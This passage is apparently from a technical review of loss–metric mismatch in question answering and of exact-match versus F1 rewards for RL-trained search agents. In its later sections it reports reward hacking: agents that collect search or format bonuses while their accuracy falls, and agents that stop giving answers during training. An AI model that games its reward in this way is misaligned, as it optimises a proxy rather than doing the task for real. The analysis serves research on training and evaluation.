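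Training on other questions can correct such a mistake, though nothing within a single question does. Guu and colleagues point out that correct solutions follow a consistent pattern across training examples and accidental ones do not, so the gradients from accidental solutions may cancel out. A model trained on many documents where a sentence about a husband answers a question about a marriage will come to assign the fourth mention a higher probability than the others.

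Min and colleagues object that the sum is the same however a model divides probability among the matches, even if only one of them is right. They also object that it differs from the usual test procedure, which returns the single most probable span. A model can therefore have a low loss and still return a wrong name, as in the "Death Wish Coffee" example.

### Results on six datasets

Min and colleagues compared the losses on four reading-comprehension datasets using a BERT reader. They also used two tasks in which a match is a calculation or a query. In DROP, the model answers numerical questions about a passage, and a match is any equation that gives the right number. In WikiSQL, the model writes a database query, and a match is any query that returns the right answer. The results are for test sets, except that those for DROP are for the development set:

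| Dataset and score | First match | Sum | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, F1 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 57.4 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| TriviaQA, open-domain, EM | 48.1 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Natural Questions, open-domain, EM | 23.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 |
| DROP, numerical answers, EM | 42.9 | 39.7 | 52.8 |
| WikiSQL, accuracy | – | 70.5 | 83.9 |

NarrativeQA's references are free-form answers that may not occur in the text, so for this dataset Min and colleagues counted as matches the spans with the highest ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score that takes word order into account.

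Min and colleagues compared the sum with labelling only the first match on five datasets, and the sum did better on only two. They suggest that the first match is a strong baseline because answers tend to appear early in these documents. Moving the loss closer to exact match therefore did not reliably improve the score. The best-span loss did best on every dataset, although it is further from exact match than the sum is.

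The largest gains were on the two tasks with the most accidental matches. WikiSQL questions have an average of 346 matching queries and a median of 5. For a question about who played guard for Toronto in 1996–1997, a query for the guard whose name comes first in the alphabet happens to return the right player. When Min and colleagues trained on groups of WikiSQL questions with different numbers of matches, the gain over the sum was largest in the groups with more than three matches.

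On WikiSQL, the reward-based method REINFORCE stayed below 10% accuracy, probably because it seldom sampled a query that earned a reward. More elaborate reward-based methods, which store and reuse successful queries, reached 72.4% to 74.8%. The best-span method reached 83.9%, not far below the 86.2% of the same network trained on the correct queries.

Min and colleagues attribute much of this success to finding all the matching queries before training. But training on the summed likelihood, with the same list and network, reached only 70.5%. An earlier method that trained on the best query without a list reached 70.2% on the development set, with a different network. Listing the queries and training on the best one seem to work well only together.

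The evidence for the best-span loss is less uniform than the table suggests. On DROP, its advantage over the sum was 13.1 points with BERT but 1.2 with QANet, which used a slightly different set of arithmetic operations. Min and colleagues also mixed the two losses during training on most datasets, to stop the model from settling on its early predictions. In an ablation labeled TriviaQA, whose scores match those for NarrativeQA, the best-span loss alone scored 55.83, the same as the sum, and the mixture scored 58.05. On DROP, mixing raised the score only from 52.31 to 52.82.

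### Matches that do not answer the question

All six mentions in the Schumann passage have an exact match of 1, so a model that selected the one in the *Seinfeld* sentence would get a perfect score even though that sentence does not support the answer. A loss that ignores the other five mentions sacrifices no exact match on this question, and it may teach the model a rule that works on other questions. Expected exact match and marginal likelihood both reward the *Seinfeld* mention. Best-span likelihood need not, so its difference from the metric is an advantage here.

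Min and colleagues tested this idea by adding worse matches. On NarrativeQA, they accepted every span whose ROUGE-L was at least as high as the fifth-best, which raised the average number of matches from 4.3 to 7.1. The score fell from 56.07 to 51.14 with the sum but only from 58.77 to 57.97 with the best-span loss. This supports the explanation more directly than the overall gains do, because only the quality of the matches changed.

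They also checked whether correct answers came from correct solutions. In samples of 50 development questions, this was true of 98% of the correct answers on NarrativeQA and 92% on DROP. On WikiSQL, 7,110 of the model's 8,421 queries returned the right answer, and 88.5% of those were identical to the query that a person had written. Some of the rest were equally valid, but some left out a condition and still returned the right answer, so accuracy based only on the answer counts them as correct.

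Guu and colleagues' remedy for accidental programs was the opposite, to spread the weight equally over all the matches. They had seen the sum put 89% of its probability on a single accidental program for one training example. After five instructions, accuracy in their three test domains changed as follows:

| Domain | Weights from the sum | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| Tangrams | 34.3 | 23.5 |
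| Scene | 33.5 | 42.4 |

Equal weights helped only in Scene, where several programs may be correct because a program can refer to the same person by shirt, hat or position. Min and colleagues assume that exactly one match is correct. The better remedy depends on how many of the matches are correct, which the metric does not measure.

### Which matches to trust

Cheng and colleagues studied this question systematically on TriviaQA and NarrativeQA. They compared three assumptions about documents that a program has split into paragraphs:

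- Every match is correct.
- Each paragraph that contains a match has at least one correct match.
- The document has at least one correct match.

Each assumption gives a different likelihood loss. Suppose one paragraph has matches with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and another has a match with 0.2. The first assumption gives a loss of $-\ln 0.3 - \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.2 = 5.12$. The second sums within paragraphs and gives $-\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.2 = 2.53$. The third sums over the whole document and gives $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, so the loss can be low even if the model gives the match in the second paragraph no probability, as long as it gives enough to the matches in the first.

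This freedom matters on TriviaQA, whose reference answers include aliases. For the question about Joan Rivers, one accepted alias is "Diary of a Mad Diva", which is related to her but is not a valid answer. One paragraph contains only this alias, so the model must learn to select it under the first two assumptions but need not under the third. Selecting it would still earn an exact match of 1.

The next table gives development scores for models that compare spans across the whole document. All were trained on sums of start and end probabilities. At test time, each model either returned the most probable span or added the probabilities of spans with the same text:

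| Assumption | TriviaQA F1, best span | TriviaQA F1, summed | NarrativeQA ROUGE-L, best span | NarrativeQA ROUGE-L, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every match | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| One per paragraph | 70.3 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| One per document | 75.1 | 75.3 | 59.1 | 59.2 |

On TriviaQA, the choice of assumption changes F1 by up to 19 points and determines how much summing at test time helps. On NarrativeQA, where nearly every paragraph with a match contains a correct one, the second assumption works best. Cheng and colleagues explain that the third assumption gives the model fewer positive examples without removing much noise.

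The best-span loss beat the sum in only one of the settings tested, the one Min and colleagues had used. In that setting, the model normalises probabilities separately in each paragraph, and the loss assumes one correct span per paragraph. The sum was consistently better when probabilities were normalised across the whole document, so the advantage of the best-span loss was specific to that one combination of model and assumption.

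Cheng and colleagues also found that it was usually better to sum the start and end probabilities separately:

$$L = -\log \sum_{i \in S} p^{\text{start}}_i - \log \sum_{j \in E} p^{\text{end}}_j,$$

where $S$ and $E$ contain the starts and ends of the matches. This loss accepts a start from one match and an end from another, so it can reward a span that matches nothing. They suggest that it works well anyway because the model predicts starts and ends independently, and that a model without this independence might behave differently.

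Combining two of the losses worked even better. On the TriviaQA test set, the combined model reached an F1 of 75.7, 4.3 points above the previous best system and 8.6 above the model of Min and colleagues, who had heavily shortened the documents. On NarrativeQA it reached a ROUGE-L of 60.5, against 59.9 for the previous best. Training first on SQuAD 2.0, where people marked the answers' positions, raised the F1 on TriviaQA to 76.3 and the ROUGE-L on NarrativeQA to 62.9.

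The extra SQuAD training also made the choice of assumption less important. On the TriviaQA development set, the F1 difference fell from 2.3 points to 0.6 between the paragraph-level model, which assumes one correct match per paragraph, and the document-level model, which assumes one per document. Most of the benefit of the better loss had come from helping the model work out which matches were right, and a model can partly learn this from the marked answer positions in SQuAD.

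### Targets weighted by overlap

These losses still treat a near miss as completely wrong. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replace the single label with a distribution in which better answers have more weight. If $R(a)$ is the reward for answer $a$, the target and the loss are

$$q(a) = \frac{e^{R(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{R(b)/\tau}}, \qquad L = -\sum_a q(a) \log P(a).$$

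The temperature $\tau$ controls how widely the target spreads probability across spans. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the target approaches the usual label. If the only candidates were the three spans from the Super Bowl passage, with F1 scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, then $\tau = 0.5$ would give "Denver Broncos" a target probability of 0.55, "champion Denver Broncos" 0.37 and "Carolina Panthers" 0.07. Training would raise the probability of "champion Denver Broncos" whenever it was below 0.37.

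With a single softmax, the gradient on a span's score is $q(a) - P(a)$, so the method avoids the slow start of reward training. If the model gave "Denver Broncos" a probability of 0.01, the update would be 0.54, compared with about 0.01 for expected exact match. The target is also fixed, so the program never has to sample from the changing model. In theory, the optimum is the same as for expected reward plus a bonus for spreading out the probability.

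Norouzi and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition and translation, not on question answering. On speech, the error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four runs. On English-to-French translation, the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 36.5 to 36.9. The translation reward counted substituted words, so this gain did not come from training on BLEU itself. In the best speech setting, nearly all training targets contained random errors, which suggests some of the benefit came from making the model less confident.

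*Robust Machine Reading Comprehension by Learning Soft labels* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to spans. It weights each span by $e^{\text{F1}}$, normalises the weights and adds them up to get targets for the start and end positions. This corresponds to a temperature of 1, at which an exact answer counts only 2.7 times as much as a span with no overlap. In a long passage, spans with little or no overlap would therefore receive nearly all of the target weight. The formula needs a limit on the candidate spans or a mixture with the original label, but the paper specifies neither.

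They compared these overlap weights with two other soft targets, using ALBERT, a pretrained model related to BERT. Uniform smoothing moves a little probability from the label to every position equally. For predicted targets, they trained several models on part of the data and used their average predictions as labels for the rest. Quoref, the third dataset, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun or other expression refers to:

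| Target | SQuAD 2.0 (EM / F1) | NewsQA (EM / F1) | Quoref (EM / F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 86.9 / 90.0 | 63.7 / 74.0 | 85.5 / 89.4 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.9 / 90.1 | 64.0 / 74.0 | 86.3 / 90.4 |
| Overlap weights | 87.2 / 90.2 | 64.1 / 74.5 | 86.8 / 90.9 |
| Predicted targets | 87.6 / 90.4 | 65.0 / 74.7 | 87.4 / 91.0 |

Averaged over the six scores, overlap weights gained 0.7 points, but uniform smoothing gained 0.4 without using the metric. Targets predicted by other models gained 1.1. An example from Zhao and colleagues may explain this larger gain. When the reference is "1050s", the span "1050s." with its full stop scores higher on overlap than "in the 1050s", although a person would be more likely to give the longer phrase. Other models' predictions reflect how annotators tend to mark answers across the whole dataset, while F1 depends only on the words of one reference.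 However, the predictions came from groups of four to six models, so part of the gain may come from combining models.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Label Smoothing on Multi-hop Question Answering*, changed the overlap weights for HotpotQA. They noticed that annotators had been inconsistent. One training answer is "18 times", for example, while the answer to a similar validation question is just "20". For each possible start word $i$, their method adds the F1 scores of all spans that begin there, and then applies a softmax:

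$$q^{\text{start}}_i \propto \exp\left(\sum_{j \ge i} F_{ij}\right).$$

This gives much sharper targets, but it penalizes missing words far more than extra words. For a two-word answer in the middle of a 120-word passage, the correct start gets about three times the target probability of the word before it, and more than 300 times that of the answer's second word. The method therefore allows "champion Denver Broncos" but almost rules out "Broncos", although their F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.67.

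On the HotpotQA test set, exact match rose from 71.27 to 72.07 and F1 from 83.57 to 84.34. These gains include the effect of a second smoothing method, which Yin and colleagues applied to the choice of documents and supporting sentences. On the validation set, answers that partly overlapped with the reference fell only from 1,556 to 1,536, while entirely different answers fell from 562 to 545. The F1-based targets were meant to reduce partial overlaps, but nearly half of the improvement came from the drop in entirely different answers. In separate tests with four random seeds, these targets did better than both uniform smoothing and the overlap weights of Zhao and colleagues.

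In *Label Distribution Augmented Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reading Comprehension*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2020) derive a target distribution over spans from the task reward for likelihood training. They report consistent gains on three datasets over both ordinary likelihood training and reinforcement learning.

Developers have also used overlap only to choose which span to label. *Pruning the Index Contents for Memory Efficient Open-Domain QA* (2021) labels every exact match in the retrieved passages. If the passage known to contain the answer has no exact match, it labels the span in that passage with the highest F1. *Context-Aware Answer Extraction in Question Answering* (2020) uses soft labels based on distance from the answer instead of shared words. Words in the answer get a label of 1, and the label shrinks by a constant factor with each step away from the answer. The model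 learns to predict these labels as an extra task, which teaches it where the relevant context is.

### Adjusting the loss during training

All of these methods fix the form of the loss in advance. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) instead changes the loss during training. A small controller network adjusts the loss parameters every 200 training steps and receives a reward of +1 if the evaluation metric then improves on held-out data and −1 if it gets worse. The main model still learns by ordinary gradient descent, and only the controller uses the policy gradient.

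For image classification, the adjustable parameters form a table with one entry for each pair of classes. Training starts with ordinary cross-entropy inside a sigmoid function. The controller can then reduce the penalty for confusing two similar classes early in training and increase it later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the adaptive loss reduced one network's error from 7.51% to 6.79%. When the metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, the adaptive loss scored 94.9% and cross-entropy scored 84.6%. A fixed loss designed for that metric scored 94.2%, so most of the improvement over cross-entropy did not require an adaptive loss.

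Huang and colleagues also rewarded the controller for reducing the training cross-entropy. The model reached a lower cross-entropy than one that minimised it directly, so changing the loss made optimisation easier even when there was no mismatch between the loss and the metric. Test error fell more when the reward was the metric on held-out data, which suggests that alignment with the metric also helped.

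They did not test the method on text. A span reader would need different adjustable parameters because the meaning of a word position, unlike that of an image class, changes from one example to the next. One candidate is the temperature of an overlap-weighted target. The controller could start with a broad target and narrow it whenever that raised F1 on held-out questions.

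## Experiments on search agents rewarded with exact match or F1

A search agent's only training signal is often the score of its final answer. In the usual procedure, which Jayadas and colleagues describe, the agent writes text until it completes a search query. A program then pauses it, retrieves a few passages, adds them to the text and lets the agent continue. An attempt ends when the agent gives an answer or runs out of searches or tokens. The program scores the answer against the reference answers and applies that score to everything the agent wrote, including its queries. It leaves the retrieved passages out of the loss because the agent did not write them.

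Search-R1 rewards only an exact match. ReSearch rewards token F1, but gives 0.1 to a correctly formatted output whose answer shares no words with the reference. Most of the experiments below use the same seven benchmarks. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly need one fact, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle need several. The usual summary is the unweighted average of the seven scores, so Bamboogle's 125 questions count as much as PopQA's 14,267.

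### Group-relative training

Many developers train these agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of $G$ attempts and gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. It then computes an advantage for each attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The full objective also limits how far each update can go:

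$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\text{KL}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good attempt's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective further. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

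If every attempt in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing about the answer. Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the Super Bowl question:

| Answer | EM reward | EM advantage | F1 reward | F1 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| champion Denver Broncos | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.40 |
| Broncos | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | +1.03 |
| Carolina Panthers | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
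| New England Patriots | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| (no answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |

When a group contains no exact match, the model learns nothing from it under exact-match reward, whereas F1 still separates near misses from answers that name the wrong team. Such groups are common with a weak model. Early in the runs by Jayadas and colleagues, about 4.5% of attempts were exact matches. If every question had that success rate, 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match. The actual share is higher because questions vary in difficulty. MaxRL also learns nothing from these groups under exact-match reward.

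One remedy for equal-score groups is to filter the questions. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* describes sampling 256 attempts at each question and keeping only questions of intermediate difficulty. This reduced the number of equal-score groups, but the lower limit was a success rate of 2.5%, and at that rate all eight attempts in a group still fail 82% of the time.

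Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can give a small difference in F1 as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If four attempts answer "champion Denver Broncos" and one answers "Broncos", their F1 scores differ by only 0.13, but the advantages are +0.5 and −2. The advantages would be the same if four attempts were exactly right and one named the wrong team. Some of the extra signal from F1 therefore concerns wording rather than correctness.

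Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. It uses this prediction as the baseline instead of comparing attempts within a group. An attempt that scores 0 still changes the model if the critic predicted a higher reward.

### Exact match ahead of F1 at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two rewards in a copy of the Search-R1 setup. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 600 steps, using PPO. A third reward was F1 with small penalties, described below. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks:

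| Training reward | 7B, EM | 7B, F1 | 3B, EM | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The exact-match reward did better than plain F1 on both exact match and F1. The gap is clear only for the larger model, and even there it varies by dataset. On exact match, the F1-trained agent was 5.9 points behind on Natural Questions but 3.2 points ahead on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its largest deficit was 7.8 points on Bamboogle, or about ten questions. Without Bamboogle, the average gap falls from 3.1 points to 2.3. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

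They partly blame answer length. During the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, answers were on average 18% longer with the F1 reward (2.85 against 2.42). The formula for F1 explains why. Suppose an answer of $a$ words shares $c$ of them with a reference of $r$ words, and the model considers adding a word that has probability $q$ of being in the reference. The expected F1 rises if

$$\frac{2(c+q)}{a+r+1} > \frac{2c}{a+r}, \qquad \text{that is, if } q > \frac{c}{a+r} = \frac{\text{F1}}{2}.$$

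For an answer with an F1 of 0.67, adding a word raises the expected F1 if the word has more than a one-in-three chance of being in the reference. It raises the expected exact-match score only if the longer answer is more likely than the shorter one to match the whole reference. However, length is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower scores, because the version with penalties has the same incentive to add words and did best on both metrics.

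The larger problem was that F1 training collapsed. At both model sizes, the score fell sharply at times during training, and so did the share of attempts with an answer. The answers that the agent did give stayed fairly stable in accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the agent learns to skip the effort of answering.

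This explanation doesn't distinguish the two rewards, because a missing answer and a wrong one also earn the same under exact match. Nor does it explain why the agent would stop answering at all. Suppose the agent answers with probability $a$ and its answers earn $m$ on average. Its expected reward is $am$, and if nothing else changes, the gradient on the score (logit) for answering is

$$a(1-a)\,m,$$

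which is positive as long as some answers earn something. Effort costs nothing under either reward, and no answer can score below zero, so the agent has nothing to gain by staying silent. The push towards answering should in fact be stronger with F1, since an answer's F1 is never lower than its exact match.

The collapse is therefore more likely to have come from the optimisation than from the incentive. The critic may have predicted F1 rewards badly, for example, or noisy updates may have left the agent producing too few answers to learn from. Xu and colleagues did not test these possibilities, but their other runs show that collapse isn't specific to F1. With an exact-match reward and a prompt that required written reasoning before every action, the agent also stopped answering late in training. Asked when the first *Curious George* book came out, it found a passage that gave 1941, then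 repeated "1941" in one reasoning block after another without submitting it. Exact-match training also collapsed frequently when they replaced PPO with GRPO.

Their remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered:

$$R = \text{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{no answer}].$$

With the penalties, a wrong answer earned more reward than no answer, and training no longer collapsed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, exact match rose from 0.391 to 0.429 and F1 from 0.471 to 0.525. But the team did not add the same penalties to the exact-match reward, so the result shows that the penalties stopped the collapse in F1 training but doesn't show whether F1 is the better reward when both have penalties.

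The size of the advantage also depends on the algorithm. Xu and colleagues used REINFORCE to train agents on exact match and, for their final system, on F1 with penalties. The seven published scores for the larger model average 0.425 with exact match and 0.442 with F1 and penalties; for the smaller model, they average 0.328 and 0.331. (The paper lists 0.437 instead of 0.425, apparently by averaging the single-fact and multi-fact groups separately.) Switching to F1 with penalties therefore gained 1.7 points for the larger model and 0.3 for the smaller one under REINFORCE, compared with 0.7 and 2.4 under PPO. The differences between the two better rewards could be mostly chance, because the gains vary so much and no runs were repeated.

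### F1 ahead of exact match at 0.8 billion parameters

Jayadas and colleagues found the opposite order with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue alone, using groups of five attempts, and tested it on 51,713 questions from the seven benchmarks. They compared exact match, plain F1, and F1 with ReSearch's floor of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds, which controlled the order of the data and the sampling. The table gives the average exact match of the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps, the longest period that all nine runs covered:

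| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with format floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

All nine runs improved greatly on the untrained model, which scored 0.092. The exact-match reward produced the lowest exact-match score with every seed. It also produced the lowest F1 score (0.340, against 0.393 for the plain F1 reward and 0.389 for the F1 reward with the floor) and the lowest score on a more lenient metric that accepts any answer containing the reference.

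If the reward made no difference, exact match would come last at all three seeds with a probability of 1/27, or about 0.037. The probability that at least one of the three rewards would do so is 0.111. Jayadas and colleagues report both because they chose exact match in advance as the reward to test but did not predict that it would lose.

The exact-match agents did worse mainly because they often failed to finish. On the four multi-fact benchmarks, 22.8% of their attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for plain F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Two searches was the most successful number for every reward, and among completed attempts that used two, the exact-match agents were the most accurate, scoring 0.386 against 0.378 for plain F1 and 0.341 for F1 with the floor. This comparison could favour the exact-match agents, since the attempts they failed to finish may have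 been on harder questions.

A large part of the task was learning to finish with a valid answer. At the start, 72–75% of training attempts produced none, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. By the end of their runs, both kinds of F1 agent hit the limit in about 1% of attempts, while the exact-match agents still hit it in 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6%. In the longest run, the average number of searches fell from 6.6 to 3.4 under plain F1 training and from 6.5 to 6.2 under exact match.

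A plausible reason is that the push towards answering is, by the formula, proportional to the average reward. Early in training, that average was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with F1 and 0.113 with the floor, which matches the order of the unfinished-answer rates. The explanation that Xu and colleagues gave for the collapse of F1 training fits exact match better, because a finished wrong answer often earns some reward under F1 but under exact match earns no more than an attempt that ran out of tokens.

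Jayadas and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which exact match gives too many groups equal scores. They did not record how often this happened. As evidence, they report that the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients at every seed, and that at two seeds the agent's choices stayed about as random as at the start. A weak training signal would explain both results, but so could other differences between the rewards. Groups larger than five might reduce the problem without changing the reward. At a 4.5% success rate, for example, all attempts would fail in 48% of groups of 16, compared with 79% of groups of five.

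Several other features of the experiment weaken the result:

- The team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report its score. They consider only the 6.9-point gap between exact match and plain F1 at seed 44 clearly larger than the error this could introduce.
- The comparison stops at 180 steps, a little over half a pass through the data. At seed 44, the exact-match agent later rose from 0.249 to 0.318, ahead of F1 with the floor at 0.309. Exact match may simply start more slowly, as the theory predicts.
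- Choosing the best checkpoint hides temporary failures. At seed 43, the test score of the plain F1 agent collapsed between steps 130 and 190 and then recovered, which barely affects the table.

### Two more comparisons

Jayadas and colleagues also report a small test by the developers of R1-Searcher, a search agent from 2025. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with each reward, and F1 did better than exact match. Xu and colleagues found the opposite with a model of the same size.

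Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, built an agent that sends three queries at once and then writes a summary of what it found. The reward was the answer's F1 plus two bonuses of 0.1, one for using several queries and one for a summary that contains the reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average exact match was 0.416 with the F1 reward and 0.403 when exact match replaced F1. The scores are averages of three runs, and the F1 reward gave higher scores on all seven benchmarks.

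But the swap also affected how easily the agent could earn the bonuses, which it received only if its answer scored above zero. One correct word was enough under F1, whereas exact match required the whole answer to be correct. The exact-match agent therefore had less incentive to search and summarise well, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the answer reward.

### Bonuses for format and search behaviour

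Adding a bonus makes the training reward a less reliable guide to correctness. At seed 44, the run by Jayadas and colleagues with the format floor had the highest peak reward and the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training:

| Training reward | Peak reward | Peak exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with format floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |
| F1 | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |

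The floor rewards wrong answers as long as they are well formed. The differences in exact match are small, but they show that a developer can't compare rewards by their training curves. Because the floor applies only when F1 is zero, a long answer with an F1 of 0.05 also gets a lower reward than a well-formed answer with no correct words.

The floor helped the agent finish but hardly changed its average exact match, which was 0.307 with the floor and 0.305 without it. At seed 42, the share of valid answers was 8.9 points higher with the floor, but exact match was only 0.9 points higher. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* also reports that a small bonus for wrong answers in the correct format had almost no effect. These bonuses seem to matter mainly when an agent is at risk of not answering, as in the PPO runs.

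Bonuses for how the agent searches can do more harm. When Liu and colleagues gave their two bonuses whether or not the answer was right, average exact match fell from 0.416 to 0.364, below the 0.397 the agent scored with no bonuses. This was presumably because the agent could earn the bonuses without answering correctly.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a similar failure. Verma gave a search agent points for F1 and added points for grounding its answer in sources, searching efficiently and using the correct format. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while exact match on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma reports that the problem stopped when he multiplied the added points by a factor that is zero when F1 is zero and rises with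 F1. He also saw an agent trained on F1 alone collapse after making more and more useless searches. These results are informal and come from small experiments, and Verma says that several of his result sets disagree, so they add only a little to the evidence from Liu and colleagues.

Rewarding search separately can work if training on the answer reward comes afterwards. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first studied an agent trained only on exact match. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agent skipped searching, repeated a query or sent an invalid one in 23% of its attempts. They then trained an agent in two stages with GRPO. In the first, the agent earned a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contained the reference answer, regardless of its own answer. In the second, it earned the usual exact-match reward.

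Average exact match was 0.363 after both stages, compared with 0.336 when exact match was the only reward, and flawed searches fell to 7%. With 7 billion parameters, the average was 0.418 after both stages and 0.396 with the exact-match reward alone. The baseline scores match those published for Search-R1, so differences in setup may explain some of the gain.

The first stage could not have continued alone, because exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, even though the agent kept getting better at retrieving the answer. Starting the second stage after this drop made training slower and less stable. Adding the two rewards from the beginning gave 0.350, between the other two results. Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty of 0.2 for flawed searches in the first stage, which lowered the final score from 0.363 to 0.347. In contrast, the penalties used under PPO rescued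 F1 training after the agent had stopped answering altogether.

### A model's judgement as the reward

Some developers replace word overlap with a reward from another language model, which judges whether the agent's answer is correct given the question and the reference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* compares this reward with F1 by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and live web search. The judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap model. Over three runs, the agent trained on its judgments finished well ahead of the one trained on F1, according to the published learning curves.

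The paper's examples suggest how an F1 reward could train an agent toward wrong answers and away from right ones. A birth date of June 16, 1909 has an F1 of 0.67 when the reference is June 16, 1911, so GRPO would raise the probability of the wrong date if every other attempt scored zero. The answer "Second" has an F1 of 0 when the reference is "2", so GRPO would lower its probability if another attempt in the group answered "2". A competent judge would avoid both errors by marking the date wrong and "Second" correct.

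The judge scores each answer 0 or 1, so all the answers in some groups get the same score, as happens with exact match. F1 scores are finer-grained, but F1 did worse as a reward. A graded reward is therefore not always better, even with GRPO. An agent that often succeeds needs partial credit less, and may be harmed more when wrong answers get credit.

The test score also came from a language model, though, which favoured the agent trained with a judge's reward over the one trained on F1. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger relative of the model that gave the reward, marked the test answers, and the two models agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The judge-rewarded agent had therefore trained on almost exactly the test metric. The experiment is good evidence that closing the loss-metric gap can help, but whether the answers were also better for readers depends on how well such judges agree with people.

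### Why the comparisons disagree

The next table lists the comparisons together. The scores are average exact match unless the table gives another measure, and they are comparable only within a row because the models and training data differ:

| Study | Model size | Algorithm | Result by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | PPO | Exact match 0.422, F1 0.391, F1 with penalties 0.429 |
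| Xu and colleagues | 3B | PPO | Exact match 0.297, F1 0.288, F1 with penalties 0.321 |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | GRPO | Exact match 0.271, F1 0.305, F1 with format floor 0.307 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3B | GDPO, a variant of GRPO | Exact match 0.403, F1 0.416, both with bonuses |
| R1-Searcher | 7B | Two-stage training | F1 better than exact match |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B | GRPO | Exact match 0.396, retrieval then exact match 0.418 |
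| Wang and colleagues | 3B | GRPO | Exact match 0.336, retrieval then exact match 0.363 |
| *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* | 7B | GRPO | Model's judgement better than F1, as scored by another model |

The training algorithm may better explain why the studies disagree about exact match and F1 than model size does, since each reward did better once at 3 billion parameters and once at 7 billion. Plain F1 did worse than exact match only under PPO, which can learn from an attempt even when similar attempts have the same score. F1 did better in both experiments known to have compared attempts within a group, where a model rewarded with exact match learns nothing from groups that contain no correct answer. But the studies also differ in their prompts, training data, bonuses and length limits, and none ran both rewards under both algorithms.

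Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the agent stops answering, and that nobody yet knows what predicts this. In both their experiment and the one by Xu and colleagues, agents trained with the less successful reward failed to answer more often, although a different reward did worse in each experiment. These experiments may therefore largely measure whether training teaches the agent to give an answer, and to a lesser extent the effect of choosing between whole and partial credit.

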